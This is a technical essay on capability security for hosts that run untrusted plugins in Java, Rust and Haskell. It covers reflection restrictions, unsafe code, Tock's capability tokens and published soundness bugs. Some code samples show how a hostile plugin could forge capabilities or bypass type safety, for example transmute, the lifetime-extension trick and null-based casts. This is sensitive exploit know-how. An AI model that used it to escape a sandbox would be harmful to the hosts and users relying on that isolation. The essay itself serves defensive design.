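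Microsoft went further and removed the deserializer `BinaryFormatter` from its .NET platform. `BinaryFormatter` had been part of the .NET Framework since 2002, and it let the incoming bytes specify which types of object to create. Microsoft attributes the security problem to that design rather than to a coding error, and says it looked for a sound version with only minor incompatibilities but found none. The company left `BinaryFormatter` out of the first release of .NET Core, a rewrite of the platform, but restored it in the second because customers had no clear way to migrate. In .NET 8 it threw an exception by default, and since .NET 9, released in 2024, the built-in version always throws one.

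Developers can still restore it with a separate, unsupported package, and the older .NET Framework keeps the original. For programs that have to read existing files, Microsoft supplies a decoder that reports what the bytes contain without creating the objects they describe. The program can then inspect the values and call the ordinary constructors. A host could sensibly restore stored permits the same way, provided it keeps its own record of which ones it issued.

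### Integrity by default

Libraries for serialization, testing and other tasks depend on deep reflection, so Java's developers kept it but applied integrity by default, the policy that also governs native code. Under this policy, a library can break another component's access rules only if the application's developer, or the person deploying the application on that developer's advice, allows it, usually with a command-line option.

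Pressler and colleagues justify this by arguing that the application's developer is accountable to its users, while the developers of its libraries are not. Including a library doesn't amount to consent either, since the application's developer may not know that the library uses deep reflection, or even that the application includes it. Putting the permissions on the command line lets anyone see which guarantees no longer hold for the application.

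JDK 9, released in 2017, added modules to Java, which are groups of packages with a controlled boundary. Code outside a module cannot use `setAccessible` on the private fields of the classes inside, unless the module or the application's developer opens the package. If `EvenCounter` is in its own module, the three-line attack from another module fails at the second line. But many applications still put their code on the class path, where the attack still works because all the code belongs to a single unnamed module.

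The policy also needed rules for changing final fields. In *JEP 500*, Pressler and Buckley explain that Java has allowed this through deep reflection since JDK 5, so that other serialization libraries could match the JDK's own. They now consider that decision a poor choice. Relatively little code changes final fields, but because any code might, neither programmers nor Java's optimizer can rely on those fields staying the same. If the optimizer could, it could compute an expression once and reuse the result, which often makes further optimizations possible.

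Under the new rule, code may change a final field only if three conditions hold:

- A call to `setAccessible` on the field has succeeded.
- The field's package is open to the module that makes the change.
- The application's developer has given that module permission with `--enable-final-field-mutation`.

The second condition is needed because the object that represents a field in reflection stays accessible once `setAccessible` has succeeded. One module could therefore prepare the object and pass it to another that has no right to the field. Java now checks the module that makes the change.

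As an exception, serialization libraries can use the JDK class `ReflectionFactory` to set final fields without the developer's permission, but only in `Serializable` classes. In March 2026, a programmer asked on an OpenJDK (2026) code review how to keep setting final fields in other classes. The programmer had been creating objects with `allocateInstance` and then setting their final fields by reflection, which produced a `Foo` containing 2 although its only constructor always stores 1. A developer replied that there was no plan to support this. JDK 28, which is in development, also stops an older `ReflectionFactory` method from creating objects of non-`Serializable` classes.

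The exception makes sense for libraries, but it still allows the permit attack. A plugin can use `ReflectionFactory` or ordinary deserialization to create a `FolderPermit` with any folder, even under the strictest setting for final fields.

### Allow, warn, deny

Java introduces each restriction in stages, because many existing programs would otherwise break after an upgrade. As with native code, a temporary option can be set to `allow`, `warn` or `deny`, and its default typically moves from `allow` to `deny` over several releases. Developers can choose `deny` early to find out what would break. Once `deny` is the default, they can go back to `warn` for a while but not to `allow`, and eventually Java ignores the option.

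Reflection on the JDK's own internals has gone through every stage of restriction. According to the slides *JEP 500* (Buckley 2026), JDK 9 permitted it with a warning, JDK 16 denied it by default, and JDK 17 ignored the temporary option. Final fields are at an earlier stage. JDK 26 made `warn` the default, and two further proposals, not yet numbered or scheduled, are to make the restriction permanent.

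Java is due to remove the memory methods of `sun.misc.Unsafe` because it now has safer replacements. JDK 23 marked them for removal, and JDK 24 began to print a warning the first time a program uses one (OpenJDK, *Implement JEP 498*). Inside Java (2025), a site run by Oracle's Java team, said in early 2025 that JDK 26 was expected to throw exceptions instead. That change does not appear to have happened yet. JDK 27, the current release, came out on 15 September 2026, and none of the nine feature proposals listed in HappyCoders' *Java 27 Features (with Examples)* changes the rules for `Unsafe` or final fields.

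The position in JDK 27 is therefore:

| What the code does | How the application's developer permits it | Default in JDK 27 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses deep reflection on a closed package in another module | `--add-opens` | Exception | None |
| Uses deep reflection on other class-path code, except to change final fields | No permission needed | Allowed | None announced |
| Changes a final field by deep reflection | `--enable-final-field-mutation` | One warning per module | Exception |
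| Calls a memory method of `Unsafe` | Temporary option only | One warning per run | Exception, then removal |
| Calls `Unsafe.allocateInstance` | No permission needed | Allowed | Removal after a replacement exists |
| Attaches an agent to a running program | `-XX:+EnableDynamicAgentLoading` | Warning | Error |

Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* explains that Java prints only one warning about final fields if an entire application is on the class path, because it counts all that code as one module. If a harmless library changes a final field first, a plugin's later change produces no warning. The `debug` setting reports every change.

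### Will every application need the flags?

In August 2023, Ryan Schmitt, a Java programmer, objected to the policy on an OpenJDK mailing list. Almost all the real applications Schmitt had seen needed options such as `--add-opens` to move from JDK 8 to JDK 11 or later, and nearly all of those at Schmitt's company used native code. Schmitt argued that if every application needs the options, people will add them without thinking, just as they click through cookie banners. Schmitt still guessed that the policy was worthwhile, because its real purpose was to push library authors away from these features. The draft policy made much the same point. The platform had to make strict rules the default, because few applications could ever opt in while their libraries broke those rules.

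Pressler replied the next day that new applications need no `--add-opens` options in production, and that in 15 years most applications would be ones that had not yet been written. Pressler also denied that the warnings were false alarms. An application that needs many of these options depends on JDK internals that may change at any time, so a future update is likely to break it whether or not Java gives a warning.

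This is a good answer when library authors have something better to move to, but they haven't always had it. A complaint filed with OpenJDK after the `Unsafe` warnings began points out that the replacement for `Unsafe`'s access to memory outside Java's heap appeared only in JDK 22, while most libraries still had to support JDK 21. Library authors could either maintain two versions of their code or tell users to silence the warning. The complaint predicted that most applications would silence it. Oracle's *Preparing for final Field Mutation Restrictions* recommends avoiding both options for final fields and replacing the libraries that need them, which an application's developer can't always do.

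The policy would keep some value even if many applications used the options, because permissions can name particular modules. The worst outcome is that developers habitually write `ALL-UNNAMED` instead. An application that does this for one old serialization library gives the same permission to every plugin on the same class path.

### What a host with an untrusted plugin still has to do

Debate over the policy mostly concerns libraries that are careless or out of date. In a May 2023 exchange with Pressler, Dan Heidinga of Red Hat argued against overstating the danger, because all code in a process has the process's privileges and has to be trusted anyway. Pressler answered that it matters where a bug is. If a security-sensitive class leaks its own capability object, its author can find the mistake by reading that class, but reading it won't reveal that a serialization library elsewhere can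 be tricked into changing its private fields. Pressler called integrity a precondition for security but did not claim that it was itself a security mechanism.

Heidinga's premise describes ordinary Java accurately. A host that wants to run a hostile plugin in its own process should begin by choosing the strict settings now:

```
java --illegal-final-field-mutation=deny \
     --sun-misc-unsafe-memory-access=deny \
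     --illegal-native-access=deny \
     -XX:-EnableDynamicAgentLoading ...
```

These settings do not stop the theft of the `Currency` object, because it only involves reading a field. To prevent that, the host has to put its classes in a module whose packages are closed to the plugin. It also has to avoid making its capability classes `Serializable`. These steps do not block `Unsafe.allocateInstance`. `Unsafe` and `ReflectionFactory` are both in the `jdk.unsupported` module, so the host can remove them by building a custom Java runtime without that module, if none of its libraries depends on it.

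Even without reflection, a Java plugin can delete the user's files with an ordinary call to the standard library, because Java gives every class that ambient authority. Joe-E addresses both problems by checking the plugin's source code before it runs. Its verifier allows calls only to approved library methods and constructors, which exclude `setAccessible` and the constructor that opens a file by name. Scala similarly bans reflection in code written by agents.

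Compiling such a list is slow and error-prone. Java's `getParentFile` method returns the folder that contains a file, so a plugin with access to a single file could call it repeatedly to reach the root of the disk. The danger is harder to spot in a constructor that takes a folder and the name of a file inside it, but treats the name as a path from the root if the folder is missing. Joe-E excludes both and supplies a checked replacement for the constructor. A security review of a similar list for E, an earlier capability language, found that the list allowed several methods it should have excluded. Mettler and colleagues call this a substantial weakness of their approach and concede that their own list may contain similar mistakes.

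## Unsafe Rust and unforgeable tokens

Joe-E needs a list of approved methods because a dangerous Java method looks like any other. In Rust, operations that could corrupt memory require the keyword `unsafe`, so a host can have the compiler reject any plugin that uses it. A plugin without `unsafe` cannot make unchecked casts, call C functions it has declared itself, or overwrite another module's private data. It can still delete the user's files, because the keyword concerns memory rather than effects. Tock, an operating system written in Rust, nevertheless uses `unsafe` to control which drivers may use certain powers.

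### What an unsafe block permits

Rust's introductory book lists five things that code can do only where the programmer has written `unsafe`:

- follow a raw pointer, which is a memory address that the compiler does not track
- call a function marked `unsafe`
- use a global variable that can change
- implement a trait marked `unsafe` (a trait is Rust's version of Haskell's type class)
- read a field of a union, whose fields all share the same memory

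Rust's language reference adds a few more, such as declaring foreign functions and applying certain attributes.

The compiler's other checks still apply. One of them, the borrow checker, enforces a rule that a value may have either one reference that can change it or any number of read-only references, but not both at once. This code breaks the rule:

```rust
let mut x = 5;
unsafe {
    let y = &x;
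    let z = &mut x;
    println!("{} {}", y, z);
}
```

The compiler rejects it despite the `unsafe`. In a similar example in *You can't turn off the borrow checker in Rust*, the compiler also warns that the `unsafe` block is unnecessary. If the programmer uses raw pointers instead of references, the program compiles, and the programmer becomes responsible for following the rule.

These remaining checks help a careful programmer, but they would not stop a hostile one. Suppose a Rust version of the host's `FolderPermit` contains only a private folder name. A plugin that may use `unsafe` can forge one:

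```rust
let forged: FolderPermit =
    unsafe { std::mem::transmute(String::from("/data/payroll")) };
```

`transmute` treats the bits of one type as another type of the same size, much like Haskell's `unsafeCoerce`.

### Sound encapsulation

Most Rust programs depend on unsafe code somewhere, usually inside a library that wraps it in a safe interface. By convention, a wrapper function is sound if safe code cannot cause undefined behavior through it, whatever arguments it is given. Undefined behavior means that the program has broken a rule the compiler relies on, for example by reading past the end of an array, and the language no longer guarantees what happens next. If safe code does cause undefined behavior through the wrapper, the wrapper's author is at fault, not the caller.

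Rust's *Working with Unsafe*, a chapter of the official guide to unsafe code, has an example that works like this one:

```rust
fn byte_at(data: &[u8], place: usize) -> Option<u8> {
    if place >= data.len() {
        return None;
    }
    Some(unsafe { *data.get_unchecked(place) })
}
```

`get_unchecked` reads an element without checking that it exists, but the `if` above has already checked, so `byte_at` is sound. If someone changes `>=` to `>`, a caller can pass index 3 for a three-element array and read the byte after the end of the array. The function is then unsound, even though the changed line is safe code.

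The line that causes the trouble can also be much further away. The same chapter sketches a growable array, `Vec`, that records how many elements it holds (`len`) and how many fit in its memory (`cap`). Its `push` method gets more memory if the two are equal, and then uses unsafe code to write the new element. Now suppose a colleague adds this method to the module:

```rust
fn make_room(&mut self) {
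    self.cap += 1;
}
```

`make_room` contains no unsafe code, but it makes `cap` wrong. If an array is full with four elements, `make_room` changes `cap` to 5, so there appears to be a free place and the next `push` writes the fifth element past the end of the array's memory. `push` can't prevent this because it has no way to check how much memory the array really has.

`cap` is a private field, so only code in the same module can change it, and `make_room` is private too, so outside code cannot call it. A reviewer therefore has to read the whole module, including its safe code, but not the programs that use it. Safe Rust has no equivalent of Java's deep reflection, which can bypass privacy.

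Rao, Yang and Xu (2024), in *Characterizing Unsafe Code Encapsulation In Real-world Rust Systems*, turn this review into a set of formulas. Suppose a safe method *m* calls an unsafe function *u*, and a safe constructor *c* created the object that *m* works on. The method and the constructor must between them establish everything that *u* requires:

required(u) ⊆ verified(m) ∪ verified(c)

If the constructor is itself unsafe, whoever calls it has promised to meet its documented requirements, so the reviewer can count those as well:

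required(u) ⊆ verified(m) ∪ verified(c) ∪ required(c)

The second formula is useful only if someone has written down the constructor's requirements. Rao and colleagues found that developers in four operating-system projects sometimes forgot to do this. They also found developers overlooking that Rust code can bypass an unsafe constructor if it can see all of the type's fields, because it can then create a value by filling them in directly.

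### Effects in safe code

Safe Rust promises that a program has no undefined behavior, which includes data races, where two threads use the same memory at once without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. It promises nothing about files or networks. This function is entirely safe Rust:

```rust
fn double(n: i32) -> i32 {
    let _ = std::fs::remove_file("thesis.txt");
    n + n
}
```

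Rust's type `i32 -> i32` covers only a function's input and output, and any code can call the standard library's file and network functions. Safe Rust therefore has ambient authority, and forbidding `unsafe` does not remove it. By contrast, Haskell's `double`, with the type `Int -> Int`, could not access files or the network without an escape hatch.

Effects can also undermine the memory guarantee. *Counterexamples in Safe Rust* (Hassnain and Stanford, 2024) collects ways for safe code to corrupt memory. For example, Linux presents each process's memory as a special file, which safe Rust can open and write to like any other. A program can also launch a debugger to alter its own memory, or change an environment variable so that a later command starts a different program from the one intended. Documentation that Rust's developers added in 2022 treats the special file as out of scope, because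 the guarantees "only cover what the program itself can do".

That is a reasonable boundary for ordinary software, where nobody writes to the special file by accident. When a host runs an untrusted plugin, the memory guarantee holds only if the host also controls which files the plugin can open and which commands it can run.

### cap-std and the limits of a library

One way to control file access is to replace Rust's file functions with ones that require a capability. The cap-std library does this. sunfishcode, in *Introducing cap-std, a capability-based version of the Rust standard library*, starts with a function that writes a greeting to a file in a temporary folder. The caller supplies the file's name, and if an attacker can influence it, a name beginning with `../../` can lead out of the folder and overwrite the user's security keys. The cap-std version takes the folder as an argument:

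```rust
fn hello(name: &Path, tmp: &Dir) -> Result<()> {
    tmp.write(name, "hello world")
}
```

A `Dir` is a capability for one folder and everything in it. `write` returns an error if `name` leads outside the folder, either directly or through a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). The check holds even if another program renames folders during the lookup, which is hard to get right with the standard functions. On recent versions of Linux, the library relies on the operating system to keep the lookup inside the folder. Elsewhere it opens and checks the parts of the path one at a time. A second type, `Pool`, is a similar capability for network addresses.

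A plugin cannot easily forge a `Dir` in safe Rust. The operating system identifies each open file or folder by a small number, which a plugin could guess, but Rust marks the function that turns an arbitrary number into an open file as `unsafe`. However, a plugin doesn't need to forge a `Dir`, because it can bypass cap-std and call `std::fs`. cap-std protects non-malicious code from malicious file names, but its introduction says that it "is not a sandbox for untrusted Rust code". Bytecode Alliance's *Capability-oriented version of the Rust standard library*, a later version of the same text, keeps the warning.

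Code that follows the rules also needs a way to get its first `Dir`. In version 0.1.0, the function that opens any folder by its path was `unsafe`, but it now takes an extra argument of type `AmbientAuthority` instead. According to cap-std's *Crate cap_std*, the library's reference page, a value of this type shows that the programmer has called the function `ambient_authority()`. Any code may call that function, so the argument doesn't restrict access. It is meant to help reviewers search for the places where a program uses authority it wasn't given.

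The ambient-authority project, which defines the argument, also supplies settings for Clippy, a Rust tool that looks for suspicious code. With these settings, Clippy reports calls to the standard library's file functions and to `ambient_authority` itself. This resembles Joe-E's approach, but Joe-E lists the functions that code may call, so any function missing from the list is unavailable. Clippy's list contains the functions that code may not call, and Clippy doesn't report calls to a function the list omits. The project's maintainers compile the list by hand and warn in the settings file that it may contain errors and omissions. Programmers also have to check by hand that the libraries they use follow the convention.

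cap-std can be part of a real sandbox if something else removes the alternatives. Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly, uses it to implement the file functions it offers to WebAssembly modules. Those modules have no other way to open a file, so they cannot bypass the library.

### Tokens in Tock's kernel

Tock, an operating system, removes the alternatives inside one program. It runs on microcontrollers, including security chips in laptops and data-center servers. Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Tock*, look back on ten years of its development, over which it has spread to tens of millions of devices. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, contains drivers and other extensions called capsules. Capsules share memory with the rest of the kernel, but the developers do not fully trust them, so they put capsules in crates (Rust's units of compilation) that forbid `unsafe`.

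A ban on `unsafe` restricts a capsule much more than it would a desktop plugin. At first, the only outside library that Tock allowed in its kernel was `core`, the part of Rust's standard library that does not need an operating system. `core` has no functions for opening files or network connections. A capsule therefore has no ambient authority, only its own data and the objects the kernel gave it at the start. It can still freeze or crash the kernel, and Tock's design relies on it not doing so.

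Some kernel functions are too dangerous to give to every capsule, such as the one that stops a running application. The developers could mark that function `unsafe`, but then no capsule could call it. As Tock's *Module kernel::capabilities* puts it, with `unsafe` alone, "code can either access all unsafe things, or none". Tock therefore makes the caller present a token. Slightly shortened, the documentation's example is:

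```rust
// in the kernel
pub unsafe trait ProcessManagementCapability {}

pub fn manage_process<C: ProcessManagementCapability>(_c: &C) {
    // restart or stop applications
}

// in trusted code
struct ProcessMgmtCap;
unsafe impl ProcessManagementCapability for ProcessMgmtCap {}
```

The trait has no operations and serves only as a label for types. `manage_process` accepts any value whose type has the label. Suppose a capsule that has received no token tries to call it:

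1. The capsule has to pass some value, so it defines an empty type of its own, `Fake`.
2. The compiler rejects the call because `Fake` does not have the label.
3. The capsule's author adds the line that would attach the label, `impl ProcessManagementCapability for Fake {}`.
4. The compiler rejects this too, because the trait is unsafe and the line must therefore begin with `unsafe impl`.
5. The author adds the keyword, and the compiler rejects the whole crate for containing `unsafe`.

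A capsule can make the call if trusted code has given it a `ProcessMgmtCap`. The token contains no data, so it takes up no memory and the check adds no overhead when the kernel runs.

Tock's documentation and the retrospective describe this mechanism the same way but differ slightly on who can create tokens. According to Schuermann and colleagues, only the code that sets up the platform at start-up can. According to Tock's *Trait ProcessManagementCapability*, any trusted crate allowed to use `unsafe` can. The compiler enforces only the wider rule. Tock also has a macro that creates a token in one step, and according to *Macro create_capability*, crates that forbid `unsafe` cannot call it.

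The token's type must also stay private. `ProcessMgmtCap` has no fields, so any code with access to the type can create a value by writing its name. If a trusted crate made the type public and capsules could import it, those capsules could create tokens without `unsafe`. This would be the same mistake as exporting `UnsafeRIO` from the host's Haskell module.

The documentation lists about ten tokens. One lets its holder allocate memory, and another lets its holder start the kernel's main loop. Starting an application requires a different token from managing one, because the code that starts an application must first check that the application's identifier is unique. Another token lets its holder create network tokens. Capsules never receive that token, but they may receive the network tokens created with it. The tokens are fairly coarse, so a capsule that can manage applications can manage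 all of them. It can also lend its token to another capsule.

Stopping an application does not corrupt memory, so this is an unusual use of `unsafe`. Schuermann and colleagues note that safety in Rust has come to mean only the absence of undefined behavior, and that the keyword has sometimes been used in Tock for other kinds of correctness. The compiler enforces the rule either way, but a reviewer who finds `unsafe impl` in Tock has to work out whether it puts memory at risk or grants a permission.

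### Keeping unsafe code in bounds

Tock's kernel has grown considerably over the decade, while the amount of unsafe code in it has stayed about the same. Schuermann and colleagues report that keeping the total low takes constant maintenance and doesn't follow automatically from using Rust. Forbidding `unsafe` in whole crates worked well because contributors knew what was expected. In crates that allow it, developers kept finding new uses for it, often to support unusual hardware, and then built other code on top of them. Some of those uses are now hard to understand and remove. The developers wish they had created more standard wrappers, like the tokens, early on.

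They also found soundness errors at the boundary between the kernel and its applications, which may be written in C. An application can share a block of its memory with a capsule. The capsule originally received the block as a reference that no other reference was allowed to overlap, but an application could share the same block twice. The optimizer could then wrongly assume that a write through one reference left the other's data unchanged. Checking for overlaps would have been too slow on such small devices, so the developers switched to a type that lets the contents change at any time. An application could also take back its memory by sharing an empty block at address zero. A Rust reference must never have this address, which Rust uses to mean "no reference". The kernel now substitutes a different address.

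A third problem was that the design relied on capsules to release an application's memory when the application asked for it back. The compiler couldn't stop a capsule from keeping a copy of the reference, so applications written in Rust could not be sound. Since version 2.0, released in 2021, the kernel has held the memory itself and lent it to the capsule for the length of one function call. This required redesigning the interface between applications and the kernel, which broke existing applications.

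The developers have also relaxed the rule against outside libraries. Security chips need cryptography, and the developers judged it riskier to write their own than to use well-maintained libraries, some of which have been formally verified. They now allow certain cryptography libraries with few dependencies, but they consider the general problem of trusting outside libraries unsolved.

### What forbid(unsafe_code) misses

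Tock's tokens depend on a single line at the top of each capsule crate:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
```

`#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject `unsafe` anywhere in the crate, including in trait implementations. According to Rust's *Static UNSAFE_CODE*, it also rejects attributes such as `no_mangle` and `export_name`, which set a function's name in the compiled program. These attributes could give a function the same name as one that other code depends on, so that the other code calls the wrong function.

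The lint has to be set to `forbid` rather than `deny`, because any module can switch `deny` off for itself. Debian's *lint-unsafe-code.rs*, a copy of one of the compiler's own tests, has a module that does this in a crate that denies unsafe code, and then writes an `unsafe impl`. In a capsule, that would be enough to forge a token. The blog post *forbid means forbid, until linkme needs a word* explains that nothing inside a crate can override `forbid`. A host that compiles a plugin itself should set the rule on the command line with `-F unsafe_code`, because the plugin's author could leave the attribute out of the source.

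Even then, the rule applies to only one crate. If the plugin uses a library, the library may contain any amount of unsafe code, and a hostile author can publish the two together, as with the `Helper` module in Haskell. A `forbid` line in the library proves little, because the ban is a lint, a kind of optional warning, and Rust's build tool, Cargo, makes the compiler ignore lints in downloaded libraries. The host has to decide which libraries to accept, and Rust has no equivalent of Safe Haskell's trust check.

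A macro can also generate `unsafe` code that the programmer never wrote. The same blog post describes a project that had to drop `forbid` in a few files because a macro from the linkme library broke the rule. The compiler also has an experimental attribute, `allow_internal_unsafe`, that exempts a macro from the rule. One of Rust's compiler tests confirms that a crate with `forbid` cannot define such a macro. The crate may still call one from a library.

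Some Rust code runs during compilation, which is the most serious gap for a host. A package can include a build script, which Cargo runs before it compiles the package, and procedural macros, which are ordinary programs that run inside the compiler. Both can read files and start commands without `unsafe`. Hassnain and Stanford describe a build script that tampers with the user's Rust tools, so that none of their later checks can be trusted. A host should therefore refuse packages that contain either, or compile them in a container, as GHC's manual recommends for Haskell.

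Forbidding `unsafe` also leaves the standard library in place. Tock avoids this problem because its hardware has no standard library. On a desktop computer, a host can't get the same protection by requiring `#![no_std]`, which makes a crate use `core` alone, because the plugin's author can restore the standard library by adding the line `extern crate std;`.

### Checking unsafe code

Since the compiler can't tell whether a wrapper is sound, programmers usually rely on comments that state what an unsafe function requires, and callers are expected to read them. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how this fails, using an example in which a constructor stores a memory address and a method later reads eight bytes there. In version 1 of the library, those bytes only have to be readable and initialized. Version 2 uses a different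 read operation, which also requires the address to be a multiple of eight. The types are the same, so programs written for version 1 still compile, but some of them now have undefined behavior.

Rao and colleagues replace such comments with standard tags that a program can compare. They defined 21 tags, which cover 96.1% of the public unsafe functions in Rust's standard library, excluding some platform-specific ones. While applying the tags, they found 61 faulty or missing requirements in the documentation of 27 functions, and Rust's developers accepted all the corrections. Their tool warns a caller whose tags do not match the function's requirements, so it would catch the change in version 2 if the author updated the tag. The tool does not check whether the caller's code meets the requirement.

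Miri is an interpreter that runs a Rust program step by step and reports undefined behavior when it happens. According to McCormack and colleagues, it was the only tool that could detect violations of Rust's newest rules about overlapping references, and many of the developers they studied had used it to find bugs. Most were reluctant to use it again because it was slow and did not support features they needed. Miri can run some C functions, but it cannot detect when C code breaks the rules about references. Those rules are not final, so Miri lets users choose between two versions. A hostile author could also hide an error that occurs only on an input no test run tries.

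A proof covers every input, but it takes more work. For `Vec`, it has to state what the private fields mean, such as that `cap` is the amount of memory the array really has, and then show that every function in the module keeps this true. The second step would fail for `make_room`. In 2024, not all proof tools for Rust supported unsafe code. Hassnain and Stanford tried their examples on three proof tools, Verus, Prusti and Flux, as well as on Miri and an automatic bug finder called Rudra. Miri caught some of the examples, but the tools mostly accepted the code or could not process it, because they did not model what the operating system might do to the program's memory.

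Tock's developers are exploring proof for a different reason. The kernel code that shares a timer among several users and the code that protects applications' memory have both had a series of subtle logic errors that Rust's types did not prevent. Proof tools can address such errors if someone specifies what the code should do. A proof of soundness alone would not protect a host's files. The `double` function that deletes a thesis would pass, because deleting a file is not undefined behavior.

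## Soundness bugs: holes that no one declared

A host can forbid `unsafe` in Rust, pass `-XSafe` to GHC, or leave `setAccessible` off a list of approved Java methods. These defenses block features known to be dangerous. They don't help if the compiler's rules are wrong, because a program can then obey every rule and still treat a value as having a type it doesn't have. Such soundness bugs often arise when two features that are harmless alone interact. Some remain unfixed for years after someone publishes a program that exploits them.

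### One type family with two definitions

Haskell lets different modules supply the cases of a type family. GHC has to reject cases that conflict, since a program could otherwise use one definition in one place and a different one elsewhere. GHC's *Type families + hs-boot files = unsafeCoerce*, issue 9562 in the compiler's bug tracker, shows how to hide a conflict. The trick needs an `.hs-boot` file, a stub that lists some of a module's contents so that two modules can import each other. Condensed, and with one function renamed, the program is:

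```haskell
-- A.hs
type family F a b

-- B.hs-boot, the stub for B
oops :: F a b -> a -> b

-- C.hs imports oops from the stub and passes it on

-- B.hs, which imports A and C
type instance F a b = b
oops :: F a b -> a -> b
oops first second = first

-- D.hs, which imports A and C
type instance F a b = a
cast :: a -> b
cast x = oops x x
```

1. In B, `F a b` means `b`. So `oops` takes a `b` and an `a` and returns the `b`, which is correct.
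2. C sees only the stub, which gives the type of `oops` but not B's definition of `F`.
3. D gets `oops` through C and defines `F a b` as `a`. Here `oops` appears to take two values of type `a` and return a `b`, so GHC accepts `cast`.
4. When the program runs, `oops` returns its first argument unchanged, and the caller of `cast` treats it as a `b`.

With GHC 7.8.3, a program that converted `True` to an `Int` this way printed 2882303761534249061. GHC's interactive mode loads all the modules together and reports the conflict, but compiling the files one at a time doesn't reveal it. The attack also worked when the main module had the Safe label. A plugin could therefore apply `cast` to `removeFile "thesis.txt"` and pass the result to the host as an `RIO` action.

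The bug report suggests making every stub list its module's type family cases, but calls this solution "terrible". The resolution field carried over from GHC's old tracker reads "Unresolved". The hole was still considered open in April 2021, when Eisenberg cited it in the debate over removing Safe Haskell from GHC. A host can block this particular attack by refusing plugins that contain `.hs-boot` files.

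### A Rust reference that outlives its data

Every Rust reference has a lifetime, the period during which it is valid. `&'a T` is a reference to a `T` that is valid for the lifetime `'a`, and `'static` is the lifetime that lasts until the program ends. Rust issue 25860, opened on 28 May 2015, shows how safe code can turn any reference into a `'static` one. With the names changed, the version listed as still working is:

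```rust
static UNIT: &'static &'static () = &&();

fn shorten<'a, 'b, T>(_: &'a &'b (), v: &'b T, _: &()) -> &'a T { v }

fn extend<'s, T>(x: &'s T) -> &'static T {
    let f: fn(_, &'s T, &()) -> &'static T = shorten;
    f(UNIT, x, &())
}
```

`shorten` is reasonable on its own. Its first parameter is a reference, valid for `'a`, to another reference, valid for `'b`. Such a value makes sense only if `'b` lasts at least as long as `'a`. The compiler infers this condition from the type, so the programmer doesn't have to write it down. The compiler then lets the function return `v`, which is valid for `'b`, as a reference valid for `'a`.

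The mistake happens when `extend` stores `shorten` in the variable `f`. This sets `'a` to `'static` and `'b` to the short lifetime `'s`, so the inferred condition becomes that `'s` lasts until the program ends, which is false. The compiler should check the condition here. But it may fill in the first parameter's blank type (`_`) as `&'static &'static ()`, because a function that accepts a short-lived reference can also accept a long-lived one. The parameter's type then no longer mentions `'s`, so it doesn't reveal the false condition. `UNIT` has this type, so the compiler accepts the call.

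Rust's developers have closed simpler versions. The compiler rejects the program if its author writes out the first parameter's type. Leaving the type blank used to get around that, but a test in the Rust compiler's source now records the error "lifetime may not live long enough" for that version too. The unused third parameter reopens the hole, because the latest fix doesn't cover function pointers that must work for every possible lifetime of some parameter.

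A reference that lives too long is enough to forge a capability. Suppose a plugin puts its own `FolderPermit` into an enum that can hold either a permit or a string. It takes a reference to the permit, extends the reference's lifetime, and then overwrites the enum with the string `/data/payroll`. The borrow checker allows this because it finds no remaining borrow of the enum. If the string occupies the memory that held the permit's folder name, as it normally would, the plugin has a reference to a permit for the payroll folder. Mesa's designers left the same gap in their variant records, and Rust's borrowing rules are supposed to prevent it.

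The bug became widely known through cve-rs, a library that uses it to produce buffer overflows and crashes in safe Rust. Wiz's *RUSTSEC-2025-0028*, a copy of a security advisory, describes the library as a joke that nobody should use and confirms that it contains no `unsafe` code of its own. A host that relies on `forbid(unsafe_code)` would therefore accept it.

According to Rust's *Project Zero*, a plan to fix every known soundness bug in the type system, such bugs stay open because the simple fixes would also reject a good deal of valid code. The proper repair for most of these bugs is to check the inferred conditions when a function's lifetimes are chosen. That depends on other changes to the compiler, beginning with a new version of the component that decides which types implement which traits. The developers plan to finish that component in 2026, but they list the check itself only as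 "Future".

### Null as false evidence

In Java, `B extends A` means that B is a subtype of A, so that every B is also an A, as every `Integer` is a `Number`. Amin and Tate (2016), in *Java and Scala’s Type Systems are Unsound*, use such declarations to convert a value of any type into any other without writing a cast. With the names changed, the core of their program is:

```java
static class Below<Upper, Lower extends Upper> {}

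static class Lifter<Upper> {
    <Lower extends Upper>
    Upper lift(Below<Upper, Lower> evidence, Lower item) {
        return item;
    }
}

static <T, U> U relabel(T item) {
    Below<U, ? super T> evidence = null;
    Lifter<U> lifter = new Lifter<U>();
    return lifter.lift(evidence, item);
}
```

The question mark stands for a type that the compiler doesn't know, which we can call Z. The words `super T` tell the compiler that T is a subtype of Z. The declaration of `Below` requires its second type to be a subtype of its first, so the compiler also assumes that Z is a subtype of U. Writing <: for "is a subtype of", it has

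T <: Z and Z <: U, and therefore T <: U

and it accepts a T where `relabel` promises a U.

This reasoning would be valid if `evidence` held a real object. Nobody can construct a `Below` object for `String` and `Integer`, because no type is both above `Integer` and below `String`. But Java's `null` belongs to every reference type, so the program can supply `null` instead of the evidence. Amin and Tate do the same in Scala, passing `null` for an object with a type member that must be above T and below U. Both languages had been unsound since 2004. Someone noticed the Scala bug in 2008, but the fix was postponed and nobody saw the bug's wider significance.

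In practice, the Java virtual machine throws an exception when an `Integer` arrives where the example expects a `String`, because Java's compiler inserts casts for compatibility with code written before Java had generic types. Tate, in *Java is Unsound*, attributes this to luck. Without those casts, Tate could have treated any object as an array of integers and accessed its bytes directly.

The casts don't protect every capability, though. Java discards the types in angle brackets during compilation, so a `FileHandle<ReadOnly>` and a `FileHandle<ReadWrite>` are both a `FileHandle` at run time, and `relabel` can convert the first into the second without an exception. An unchecked cast in ordinary Java does the same with only a warning, so the bug matters mostly in a safe subset that forbids such casts. Scala's capability annotations also exist only during compilation, so the virtual machine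 cannot detect a false one.

A single test cannot reliably show whether a compiler has the bug. One release of Java 8's compiler accepted the program above. The Eclipse compiler and a preview of Java 9 rejected it, but only because they processed the constraints in a different order, and both accepted a variant. Tate wrote that the Java team was working on a fix, which was difficult because programmers use every feature involved. Scala 3's optional explicit nulls setting removes `null` from ordinary reference types, which blocks the easiest form of the attack. However, Amin and Tate also have a Java version that never mentions `null` and instead reads a field before the constructor has set it.

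### What a soundness proof covers

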